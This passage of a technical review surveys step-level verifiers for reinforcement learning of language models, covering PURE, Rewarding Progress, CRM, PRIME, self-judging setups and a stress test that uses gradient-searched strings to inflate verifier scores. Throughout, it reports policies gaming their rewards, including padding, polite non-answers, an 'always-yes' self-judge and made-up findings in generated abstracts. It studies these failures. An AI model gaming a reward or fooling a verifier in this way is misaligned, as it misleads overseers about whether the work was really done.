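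The verifier trained without labels did better. Both Math models completed training on its scores alone with no sign of exploitation, so calling exploitation "inevitable" is too strong. The smaller one averaged 47.3% accuracy over three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained with the answer check. Qwen2.5-7B exploited this verifier even when a tenth of the answers were checked.

Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why this verifier held up better. More accurate error detection is unlikely to be the reason, since the verifier averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for PURE's own verifier.

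A fixed mix of rewards also failed in a very different task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that earns one reward for its working process and another for the result. After update 30, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, much as PURE's policies planned without solving. It hit the limit before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the result counted. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The process reward still guided the agent early in training, but only the result earned reward by update 30, after which the exploitation had previously appeared. Trainers can also use the step verifier only when the answer check gives no signal.

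## Rewarding progress towards the answer instead of correct-looking steps

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) changes what the step scores measure, while Clip, Delta and PURE change how a trainer combines them. Its verifier scores a step by how much it raises the chance of reaching the right answer, so a true but useless remark should get no reward. The paper reports a gain of more than seven points over outcome-only training, far more than Clip and Delta achieved.

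### Value, advantage and the prover

Take some model $\mu$, a text so far $s$ and a next step $a$. The step's value $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the chance that $\mu$ reaches the right answer if it continues from there. The step's advantage is the change in that chance:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Here $V^\mu(s)$ is the chance of success before the step. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time from the current point, and a good step raises this to 50%, the step has a value of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.2. Restating the question has a value of 0.3 and an advantage of zero.

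Verifiers trained on sampled completions already estimate values, so computing advantages requires no new kind of label. The trainer gets a step's advantage by subtracting the verifier's score before the step from its score after it. Setlur and colleagues call a verifier used this way a process advantage verifier.

They measure progress under a separate model, the prover, which need not be the policy being trained. In the update, each step of the policy $\pi$ gets the weight

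$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

The first term comes from the outcome reward, and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the prover $\mu$. A step can therefore gain credit for progress even when the final answer is wrong.

### Why the policy can't be its own prover

Using the policy itself as the prover seems natural, but it adds nothing. With $\mu = \pi$ the weight becomes

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\big) = (1+\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s,a) - \alpha V^\pi(s)$$

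The last term depends only on the text before the step, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update. The rest is the outcome-only gradient multiplied by $1+\alpha$, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

A very strong prover fails for a different reason. Setlur and colleagues build stronger provers from a policy by letting it try $K$ times and counting a success if any attempt is right, which gives

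$$Q^{\text{best of }K} = 1 - (1 - Q^\pi)^K$$

The table applies this to three invented steps from a point where the policy succeeds 30% of the time. Each cell gives the step's value, with its advantage in brackets.

| Next step | Policy itself | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful step | 0.50 (+0.20) | 0.94 (+0.18) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Restating the question | 0.30 (0.00) | 0.76 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |
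| Wrong turn | 0.10 (−0.20) | 0.34 (−0.42) | 0.97 (−0.03) |

The best-of-32 prover succeeds from almost any step, so the restatement and the useful step both get the maximum value, and even the wrong turn gets 0.97. The advantages are all close to zero, which makes them harmless, but the policy learns almost nothing from them.

When Setlur and colleagues used a prover's values as the reward instead of its advantages, the policy learned in several runs to begin its answer to every question with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Their main text describes policies that only rephrase the question, but the printed samples also contain an attempted answer, written in capitals as one run-on sentence. One sample gives 104,005 as the number of ways to choose four people from 25, when the right number is 12,650. Another correctly gives $5n+10$ as the sum of five consecutive integers starting at $n$.

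This failure is subtler than padding. Under the weights above, a step's value and its advantage differ only by $V^\mu(s)$, so swapping one for the other leaves the average update unchanged. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference in results to noise. When values are near 1, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled step, whether or not the step helped. A policy trained on limited samples can then settle on a habit that earns an easy reward before it finds anything better. Subtracting $V^\mu(s)$, the chance of success before the step, removes most of that push.

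### What makes a good prover

A useful prover has to tell the policy's possible next steps apart, and its preferences must not run against what actually helps the policy. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from one small update, which is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

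The variance measures how sharply the prover distinguishes the steps, and the product is negative if the steps that help the prover are not the ones that help the policy. (The last lines of the printed proof have a minus sign before the product, but the preceding line and the discussion both require a plus.) The proof assumes exact values and advantages, but learned verifiers only approximate them.

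If the three steps in the table are equally likely, the variance is 0.027 for the policy itself, 0.062 for best of 4 and 0.0003 for best of 32. A few extra attempts help even more on hard problems. For example, a step that raises the policy's own chance from 2% to 4% raises the best-of-4 chance from about 8% to 15%, which makes the advantage nearly four times as large.

The bound doesn't require the prover to be better than the policy. When Setlur and colleagues used verifiers to guide a step-by-step search, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter policy more than using the policy as its own prover did. In their toy task, a small network had to write a hidden five-token sequence somewhere in ten tokens. Training with the prover's advantages reached perfect accuracy in 350 updates, while outcome-only training was ineffective. But only provers in a middle range of strength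 helped.

### Results on Gemma models

The main training runs used Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned them on MATH, trained them further on the models' own correct answers, and then applied REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a small KL penalty. The verifier was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that stayed fixed throughout.

Adding prover advantages raised accuracy by 11 points for the smaller policy and 15 for the larger. Both policies ended more than 7 points above outcome-only training and reached its final accuracy in about a sixth as many updates. The formula for the outcome-only run uses the answer check as the reward, although the run's label, "ORM-RL", suggests a learned outcome verifier.

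The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though each policy overtook it within a few updates. The 2-billion-parameter policy trained with step scores was also more likely than the one trained only on outcomes to find at least one right answer in $N$ attempts, by more than 7 points for every $N$ up to 128. From 64 attempts upwards, the outcome-only policy did worse on this measure than the model fine-tuned on MATH did before further training. These results are better evidence that step scores can help a policy solve new problems than the Qwen experiments of Gao and colleagues, in which Clip and Delta hardly changed the chance of a right answer in 16 attempts.

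The saving in updates doesn't include the compute needed to train the verifier. Its training set held over 300,000 prefixes per base policy, and estimating their values took 20 completions each, or about 6 million in total. The 2-billion-parameter policy sampled only 320,000 answers in its whole training run, which had 10,000 updates of 32 answers each. Training the verifier once and using it in many runs may still save compute overall, but for a single run the answer check takes much less.

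The small batches may also have made the method look more effective than it is. An update based on 32 right-or-wrong results is very noisy, so a denser signal can help a lot. Gao and colleagues used up to 8,192 answers per batch and found that step scores added little. The small-batch runs also limited answers to 512 tokens, so they provide little evidence about policies that write long, self-correcting solutions.

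### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards for progress is an old idea in reinforcement learning, and agents have long found ways to collect them without reaching the goal. In one early experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in loops, collecting the reward on each lap. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

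Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each situation. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, add the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their theorem states that any policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it. They also showed that a bonus of any other form can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

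Without discounting, the reason is a short sum. For an answer that passes through the texts $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Adding up the bonuses cancels every potential between the first and last. If all finished answers have a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the question and so can't favour one answer over another. For example, if the potential is 0.3 at the start, 0.3 after a restatement, 0.5 after a good step, 0.2 after a mistake and 0 at the end, the bonuses are 0, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.2, which add up to −0.3. Any other answer to the question would get the same total. A cyclist who returned to the same spot would get a total bonus of zero for the lap.

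The cancellation doesn't depend on the potential being accurate, so a learned verifier can serve as the potential without changing the best policy, even if its scores are badly wrong. The guarantee fails if the trainer keeps the verifier's score for the finished answer instead of setting it to zero, because the policy can then earn reward by raising that score. Training also needs a reward based on checking the answer, since the theorem only shows that shaping preserves the best policy under an existing reward. Normalising or clipping the individual bonuses also breaks the cancellation. Retraining the verifier during a run is less of a problem. The original theorem assumed a fixed potential, but according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

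A prover's advantage seems to fit the definition of shaping exactly, because it is the difference between two successive values of $V^\mu$. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that training on the summed advantages of any policy leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas training on summed values can lead to a worse one. If the advantages are exact, their sum over an answer equals the result of the answer check minus the prover's chance of success at the start.

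But that result doesn't cover the update Setlur and colleagues used. If a step is credited with all the advantages from that point on, their sum is again the final result minus something that depends only on the earlier text. The average gradient then has the same direction as with outcome-only training, whichever prover supplies the advantages. The prover matters in *Rewarding Progress* because each step is credited only with its own advantage, so the intermediate terms don't cancel.

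This matters in practice at the chosen values of $\alpha$, which were 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger. Suppose the policy would succeed 90% of the time after one step and 50% after another, but the prover's advantage is 0 for the better step and 0.1 for the worse one. With $\alpha = 5$, the steps get weights of 0.9 and 1.0, so the update favours the worse step. The gains on Gemma therefore depend on a prover that mostly gives higher advantages to the steps that help the policy.

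Learned advantages add a further risk. Jia and colleagues bound the resulting loss, and their bound grows with the number of steps, the verifier's error, and how much more common a given step could be in a policy's output than in the verifier's training data. That last factor can be enormous for a language model free to write anything. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition, which is that maximising rewards summed over steps is safe only if the totals never rank a worse action above or level with the best one. In the table above, the best-of-32 prover's values create such a tie between the restatement and the useful step.

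### Conditional Reward Modeling

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Linking Process to Outcome*, ties the step scores to the final result through the rules of probability. The verifier estimates $h(t)$, the chance that step $t$ makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that the solution is still sound after $t$ steps is then

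$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big)$$

and step $t$ earns the reward $r_t = \log(1-h(t))$. If three steps have failure chances of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.60, their rewards are −0.11, −0.05 and −0.92. The total is −1.07, the logarithm of the 34% chance that the solution has survived.

The verifier's training must make this product match the outcome. For correct solutions, training raises $S(T)$, the product's value after the last step. For wrong ones, it lowers $S(T)$ and raises the probability that the failure began at the labelled step. PURE rejected products of step scores because they shrink in long answers, but here a long correct solution should keep a high product because the verifier was trained to give it one.

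No step can earn more than zero, so padding never raises the total. Zhang and colleagues present the reward as potential-based shaping with the potential $\log S(t)$. The algebra is correct, but the shaping theorem guarantees only that the optimal policy for an original reward is preserved, and when they train without the answer check there is no original reward. The step rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, the verifier's score for the finished answer. Without the answer check, CRM is therefore in effect an outcome verifier whose score is divided among the steps, and a policy that can fool the verifier will be rewarded for it.

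They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems with several rewards. The table gives average accuracy (%) over all six benchmarks and over the three largest. The second average excludes the competition sets, which have only 30 or 40 questions each.

| Reward | All six | Three largest |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 43.7 | 50.9 |
| Standard step verifier | 36.9 | 46.8 |
| PURE, verifier only | 42.2 | 47.8 |
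| CRM, verifier only | 48.5 | 52.4 |
| PURE + answer check | 46.7 | 54.6 |
| CRM + answer check | 49.7 | 55.2 |

Training with CRM and no checked answers beat training with the answer check on all six benchmarks, which no verifier-only run of PURE did. The margin on the larger benchmarks is about 1.4 points, though. Much of the rest of CRM's advantage comes from AIME 2024, where the model trained with CRM solved 13 of 30 questions and the one trained with the answer check solved 9. Adding the answer check to CRM lowered the 13 to 10, which illustrates how noisy scores on such small sets are.

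To detect exploitation, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of repeated two- and three-word sequences in the answers. With the standard step verifier, and with one that learned to rank steps, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell and the answers became repetitive. One policy, asked for the sum of nine terms of an arithmetic sequence, was one line from the answer, 81, when it made a mistake. It then repeated the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms" until the text broke down into fragments. With CRM, repetition stayed low, and phrases such as "let's check" became more common as accuracy rose.

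Both of those comparison verifiers give positive scores that add up, so a policy could exploit them just by writing more. Preventing that is fairly easy, and Clip and PURE's minimum also do it. A harder test would be whether CRM prevents polite replies with no solution, the exploit that ended PURE's verifier-only runs. A reply of "Thank you." makes no mistake that would make the right answer unreachable, so nothing in CRM's formula rules it out, though Zhang and colleagues report no such replies.

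In another CRM experiment, rewarding each step with $1-h(t)$ instead of its logarithm, using the same verifier, led to exploitation and cut the six-benchmark average from 48.5% to 36.8%. Taking logarithms of the standard verifier's scores also failed, which suggests that CRM needs both the logarithm and the way its verifier was trained. Two details make this less certain. Answers became very short in all the failed variants, although positive rewards of $1-h(t)$ should have favoured longer ones. The $1-h(t)$ run and the run with the standard verifier's logarithms also have identical scores on four of the six benchmarks, which is unlikely for two separately trained policies and may be a copying error.

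## Updating the verifier while the model trains

In nearly all the runs described so far, the verifier stayed frozen while the policy changed, so the answers it scored became less and less like those it was trained on. Its errors on these answers persisted because it received no new labels to correct them.

Retraining the verifier on the policy's latest answers would help, but labelling the steps takes a lot of resources. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that labelling steps by sampling takes about ten times as many samples as generating the answers alone. Their method, PRIME, needs no step labels because it trains the verifier only on whether each final answer was right. It updates the verifier in every iteration.

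### A step reward from a log-ratio

The verifier in PRIME is an ordinary language model, $\pi_\phi$, compared with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The score for a whole answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Training treats $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$, the score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by the logistic function, as the predicted chance that the answer is right. With $c(y)$ as the result of the answer check, 1 or 0, the loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no prediction:

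$$-\,c(y)\log\sigma(r_\phi(y)) - (1-c(y))\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)$$

So far this is an outcome verifier. But a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

$$r_\phi(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\phi(y_t), \qquad r_\phi(y_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Each term is the reward for one token, and a step's reward is the sum over its tokens. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the policy writes "17 + 25 = 42; 42 + 38 = 70". If the verifier assigns the first step 1.2 times the probability that the reference model does, and the second step 0.3 times, their rewards are +0.18 and −1.20. The total is −1.02, which corresponds to a 26% chance that the solution is right.

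It isn't obvious that these pieces mean anything before the answer is finished. Let $v_t$ be the sum of the rewards up to token $t$, and average $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} = \pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all the ways the reference model might continue from there. The reference model's probabilities for the continuation cancel, and the verifier's add up to one, which leaves

$$v_t = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\Big]$$

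So $v_t$ predicts the final score, giving more weight to the best continuations, and a token's reward is the change in that prediction. The reward therefore measures progress, like the prover's advantages in *Rewarding Progress*, but it is learned without sampling any completions.

The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which trained such verifiers on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics prompts. The verifiers chose among sampled answers better than the paper's reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*, though this is an easier test than serving as a reward. Adding step-level training data did not improve them further.

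The log-ratio also removes one cause of padding. On text that the reference model would write, the average log-ratio can't be above zero, so ordinary filler adds no reward on average. Text gets a positive reward only if training has made the verifier assign it a higher probability than the reference model does.

### One iteration

The policy, the verifier and the reference model all start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. Every log-ratio is therefore zero at first, and the verifier learns everything it knows from the run. Each iteration goes as follows:

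1. The policy writes several answers to each question in a batch (four in the main runs).
2. The answer check marks them, and a filter drops some questions according to how many answers were right.
3. The verifier and the reference model each read the remaining answers once, which gives the token rewards.
4. The verifier takes a training step on the same answers, with the answer check's marks as labels.
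5. The trainer computes one return from the token rewards and another from the answer check, adds them, and updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss.

The verifier can learn which steps are good by training on many answers. Wording that appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones becomes more likely under $\pi_\phi$, so the log-ratio gives it a higher reward wherever it occurs.

Rewards come from the verifier before its update in step 4. Cui and colleagues also tried updating the verifier first and then scoring the answers again, which made it more accurate but hardly changed the policy's results.

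### Gains over the answer check

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked solutions, then trained it with PRIME on 150,000 questions. Its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.2% after fine-tuning to 48.9%. PURE's best run from the same base model averaged 53.3% on a similar set, but it used different training data and skipped the fine-tuning. The answer check alone would have produced much of PRIME's rise, so the matched runs are better evidence of the verifier's effect. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five mathematics and two programming benchmarks after 240 training steps.

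| Algorithm | Answer check | Answer check + PRIME | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 | 2.9 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 | 1.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 | 3.6 |

The paper reports an average of 36.9 for RLOO with the answer check, but the seven scores average 38.1, so the gain is 2.9 points rather than the reported 4.1. All four algorithms still improved, and by more than Clip and Delta improved greedy accuracy. The advantage over RLOO also lasted in longer runs, at 3.7 points with 800 steps and about 4.4 with 16 answers per question.

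PRIME reached RLOO's final training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took about 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), almost entirely because of the verifier's update, so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time. DeepSeek's objection that retraining a verifier takes too many resources applies less to PRIME than to a method that needs new step labels.

Where the gain comes from is less clear than the name "process reward" suggests. In the REINFORCE version, a token's weight in the update is the answer check plus all the token rewards from that point on, and those rewards telescope:

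$$c(y) + \sum_{s=t}^{T} r_\phi(y_s) = c(y) + r_\phi(y) - v_{t-1}$$

The last term is only a baseline, which leaves the answer check plus the verifier's score for the whole answer, $r_\phi(y)$. Cui and colleagues tested the verifier only as a baseline, with weight $c(y) - v_{t-1}$, and got an average of 36.6%, against 36.0% for plain REINFORCE and 37.8% for the full reward. Without the small AIME set, the figures are 40.0%, 40.8% and 42.9%. The benefit seems to come from $r_\phi(y)$, which is an outcome score.

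Gao, Xu and colleagues found that adding a frozen outcome verifier to the answer check brought no benefit. A verifier updated along with the policy may help more, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether it does.

Cui and colleagues also describe their token rewards as potential-based shaping, but the shaping guarantee doesn't apply because the potential at the end of an answer is $r_\phi(y)$, not zero. If the policy fools the verifier, PRIME relies on the answer check to expose the trick, so that the next update to the verifier can lower the score.

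### Frozen and updated verifiers compared

To test that protection, Cui and colleagues trained a separate verifier on 500,000 extra solutions from Llama and Qwen models. They ran PRIME with this verifier frozen, with it updated online, and with the untrained copy of the policy updated online as the verifier. During each run, they measured how often the verifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

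The frozen verifier's accuracy started high and fell steadily, while both updated verifiers improved. Harder questions can't easily explain the decline, since the updated verifiers also judged answers from an improving policy. The policy trained against the frozen verifier did worse than the one trained against its updated counterpart.

The untrained copy did best, even though the other verifier had already been trained on half a million samples. Cui and colleagues suspect that a verifier trained only on the policy's own answers is less affected by the mismatch between its training data and what it has to score. In another test, verifier size mattered little. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, verifiers of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, larger frozen reward models clearly delayed exploitation.

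A trainer can also update the verifier in rounds. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* collects attempts with the latest policy, retrains the verifier on them, and then trains the next policy with a penalty for moving away from the latest policy. The penalty is measured from that policy instead of the original model because the retrained verifier is most accurate on attempts similar to the latest policy's.

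The option that takes the least work is to train the verifier on fresh data once, before policy training begins. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to judge answers sampled from the policy it would later reward. They report that this judge produced better policies than judges trained on other models' answers or a larger judge that they only prompted. The comparison with other models' answers directly tests the value of matching the judge's training data to the policy, but not whether the match lasts as the policy changes.

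### What PRIME needs from the answer check

PRIME uses the answer check both as part of the reward and to supply the verifier's labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that this limits PRIME to tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. The paper's verifier uses the same kind of log-ratio as PRIME's but learns from pairs of attempts, so the labels only have to show which attempt was better.

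For a proof or an essay, the labels used to update the verifier have to come from people or from another model. If they come from a model, each new batch trains the verifier to repeat that model's mistakes. Updating can correct a verifier that has drifted from its source of labels, but it can't correct a bias in the labels themselves.

A fairly accurate answer checker can still be inadequate. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are matrices, sets or piecewise functions, which are hard to compare using simple rules. The model's average accuracy across several benchmarks started at 13.3%. It rose to 16.3% with a rule-based check, and to 31.8% when a strong language model compared each answer to the reference. With a small learned checker, it fell to 9.5%, although that checker had agreed with human markers on 83% of a set of difficult comparisons. These runs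 had no step verifier, but PRIME would have passed the checker's errors into both the verifier and the reward.

This dependence also limits how much PRIME can help with signal starvation. When every answer to a question is wrong, all the labels are 0 and the verifier has no correct answer to learn from. It may still rank the wrong answers using what it learned from easier questions, but online updating was meant to avoid that kind of extrapolation.

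### When the policy is its own judge

PRIME's policy and verifier start as copies but have separate parameters. Sharing one set would save memory and compute, but it introduces a new failure. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and a forbidden word. The model wrote an answer, then judged it yes or no on each item of a checklist, and its reward was the share of yes verdicts. Checklist items aren't reasoning steps, but a model scoring its own steps would have the same incentive to answer yes.

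If $\theta$ controls both the writing and the judging, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first part makes well-scored answers more likely. The second part raises the scores of whatever the model already writes, and would be zero with a separate judge. Training can therefore raise the reward by making the judge more permissive, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse". On IFEval, a test whose requirements a program can check, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

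Weak judging alone doesn't explain this. When Dash and colleagues used the initial model as a separate judge, the policy was at 73.8% after 200 steps and had neither improved nor collapsed.

The remedy has three parts. The judge votes several times on each item, which reduces noise. It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels and on the policy's recent answers, which its own votes label when a large enough majority agree. Finally, a penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on answers that failed the checklist as a whole. The penalty applies only to items with at least one yes vote, and it exempts fully successful answers so that it doesn't discourage correct yes votes.

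| Safeguards | IFEval after 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Known labels, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Known labels, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.6 |
| The same, plus recent answers | 76.3 |
| The same, with 8 votes | 77.0 |

The penalty has to be light, because a heavy one also discourages correct yes verdicts. But these runs lasted only 100 steps and the collapse was measured at 400, so they don't show that the safeguards keep working that long. The three-point gain is also modest. With a separate 20-billion-parameter judge, the same policy reached 82.4% after 200 steps.

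### Answers that are easy to judge

A shared model can also raise its judging reward by making the judge's task easier. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs, giving each a score. The reward for writing was based on test cases, and the reward for judging depended on how close each score came to the test result.

Singh and colleagues warn of an "empty solution loop". If the judge trains on pairs of wrong programs, the model can drift towards writing empty or trivially wrong ones, because they are easy to recognise and judging them correctly earns the full reward. An empty program earns nothing from the tests, but once every program in a group fails, the writing reward provides no signal to correct the drift, while the judging reward continues.

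Their rule is to train the judge only on pairs that contain at least one correct program, so a model that stops solving problems also loses its judging reward. However, hard questions then rarely contribute to the judge's training. With four programs per question and a 5% success rate, all four fail 81% of the time, which leaves no pairs to train on from that question.

They also had to stop the judge from scoring everything near the middle. After rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1, they gave no reward for a score more than 0.2 away from the test result. Without that cut-off, a judge that can't tell whether a program works gets an average reward of 0.5 whatever score it gives. The cut-off removes the reward for a score of 0.5, while a score of 0 or 1 still gets 0.5 on average.

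With both rules, and without using the judge to pick answers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher on three programming benchmarks than when trained on test results alone. Singh and colleagues don't measure how quickly the empty-solution loop develops, so the case for the pairing rule is mainly theoretical.

One experiment tested fresh data directly by training the judge on the current model's programs in one run and, in another, on programs that the starting model had written before training. When each trained model then chose among its own programs, the one trained with fresh data did better on all three benchmarks. Neither run used the judge to set the reward for writing programs, so the comparison supports keeping a verifier's data current but doesn't test resistance to exploitation.

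### Slowing the judge down

Joint training can also fail because the judge learns too fast. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, dropped the answer check. Their judge, a separate model, takes a question and a final answer and estimates the probability that the answer comes from a set of reference answers instead of the policy. That probability is the policy's reward. If the judge recognises every generated answer as the policy's, all rewards are close to zero and the differences between them carry little information about quality.

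An update gate is meant to prevent this. After a warm-up period, the trainer tracks a moving average of the judge's accuracy and skips the judge's updates while that average is above a threshold, 90% for multiplication and 75% for most other tasks. The gate can skip at most 20 or 50 updates in a row, so that the judge doesn't stay frozen. In the hardest experiment, Bou and colleagues also mixed old answers into the judge's training so that it would still detect earlier tricks, and computed rewards using a slowly moving average of the judge's parameters.

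On three tasks with known answers, they compared the judge's reward with the answer check and with plain imitation of the references. The figures are accuracy in per cent, except in the puzzle row, which gives average reward out of 100.

| Task | Answer check | Judge the size of the policy | Largest judge | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 | 0.5 |
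| Arithmetic puzzle in code | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 | 44.9 |
| Chemical formulas | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 94.5 |

A large judge thus matched the answer check, but the conditions favoured it. The runs that used a judge lasted longer, and the best judge for the puzzle had 32 billion parameters, while the policy had 1.7 billion. The judge's prompt for multiplication also described the references as exact products, and its prompt for the puzzle set out the rules, so the judge had the criterion for a right answer as well as examples. These comparisons vary the judge's size but not the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

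Bou and colleagues also compared a frozen judge with a co-trained one on a task with no right answer: writing abstracts that resemble a collection of biomedical papers. With a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the reward kept rising while the topics narrowed, until 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and their variety recovered after an early dip. The two judges were different models with different instructions, so updating may not explain the whole difference.

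Such a judge rewards resemblance to the references, and text can resemble them without being true. In the last experiment, the policy learned to write abstracts for grant proposals from their titles alone. Biomedical experts who compared its abstracts with real ones mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time. The later abstracts were more coherent, and they supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings that the model had made up.

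## Near-perfect verifier scores with few correct answers: a stress test of published verifiers

A trainer who doesn't want to update a verifier during training can download a published one and keep it frozen. *Reward Under Attack*, a March 2026 paper, tests two families of published verifiers used this way. One is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained on labels that passed the agreement filter described earlier. The other is Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which Skywork, an AI team at the company Kunlun, released in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

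To stress-test the verifiers, the researchers edited existing solutions, then searched directly for text that raises the score, and finally trained policies with the score as the reward. The trained policies earned scores above 0.9 out of 1 while getting less than 4% of the problems right.

### Edits to style and to logic

For the first level, the researchers edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four edits change only the wording. The other four remove or alter the question, or add an unfounded assumption to the reasoning. The table gives the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter verifiers.

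| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make a step wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make a step more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

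Both verifiers nearly ignored changes of wording, as they should. Their response to the other edits was uneven. The Skywork verifier took off only 0.15 for an invented assumption. The Qwen verifier penalised a solution heavily when its numbers contradicted the question, but much less when the solution belonged to another question altogether. (A figure caption in the paper describes the Qwen verifier as missing invented assumptions, which doesn't fit the drop of 0.78 in the summary statistics.)

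The edited solutions make up PRM-BiasBench, a public benchmark that first appeared in 2025 with a forerunner of the paper, also called *Reward Under Attack*. GPT-4o checked that each edit did what it was meant to do, and the researchers inspected cases by hand if the score had moved by more than 0.5. If an edit meant to corrupt the argument does it no real harm, the score should barely change, so nobody inspects the case. Unless GPT-4o catches it, the benchmark counts it as an error that the verifier missed. One published example adds the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, which may or may not affect the rest of the solution.

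### Searching for text that raises the score

At the second level, the researchers used the verifier's gradients to find a short string of tokens that raises the score of a flawed solution. They optimised each string on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, then added it to eight solutions from AIME 2025 to see whether it still worked. For the Skywork verifiers, they put the string at the end of the solution. The Qwen verifier's score for a solution was its lowest step score, which text added at the end can't raise, so for that verifier they put the string between the question and the solution.

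| Verifier | AIME 2024, no string | AIME 2024, 100 tokens | AIME 2025, no string | AIME 2025, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

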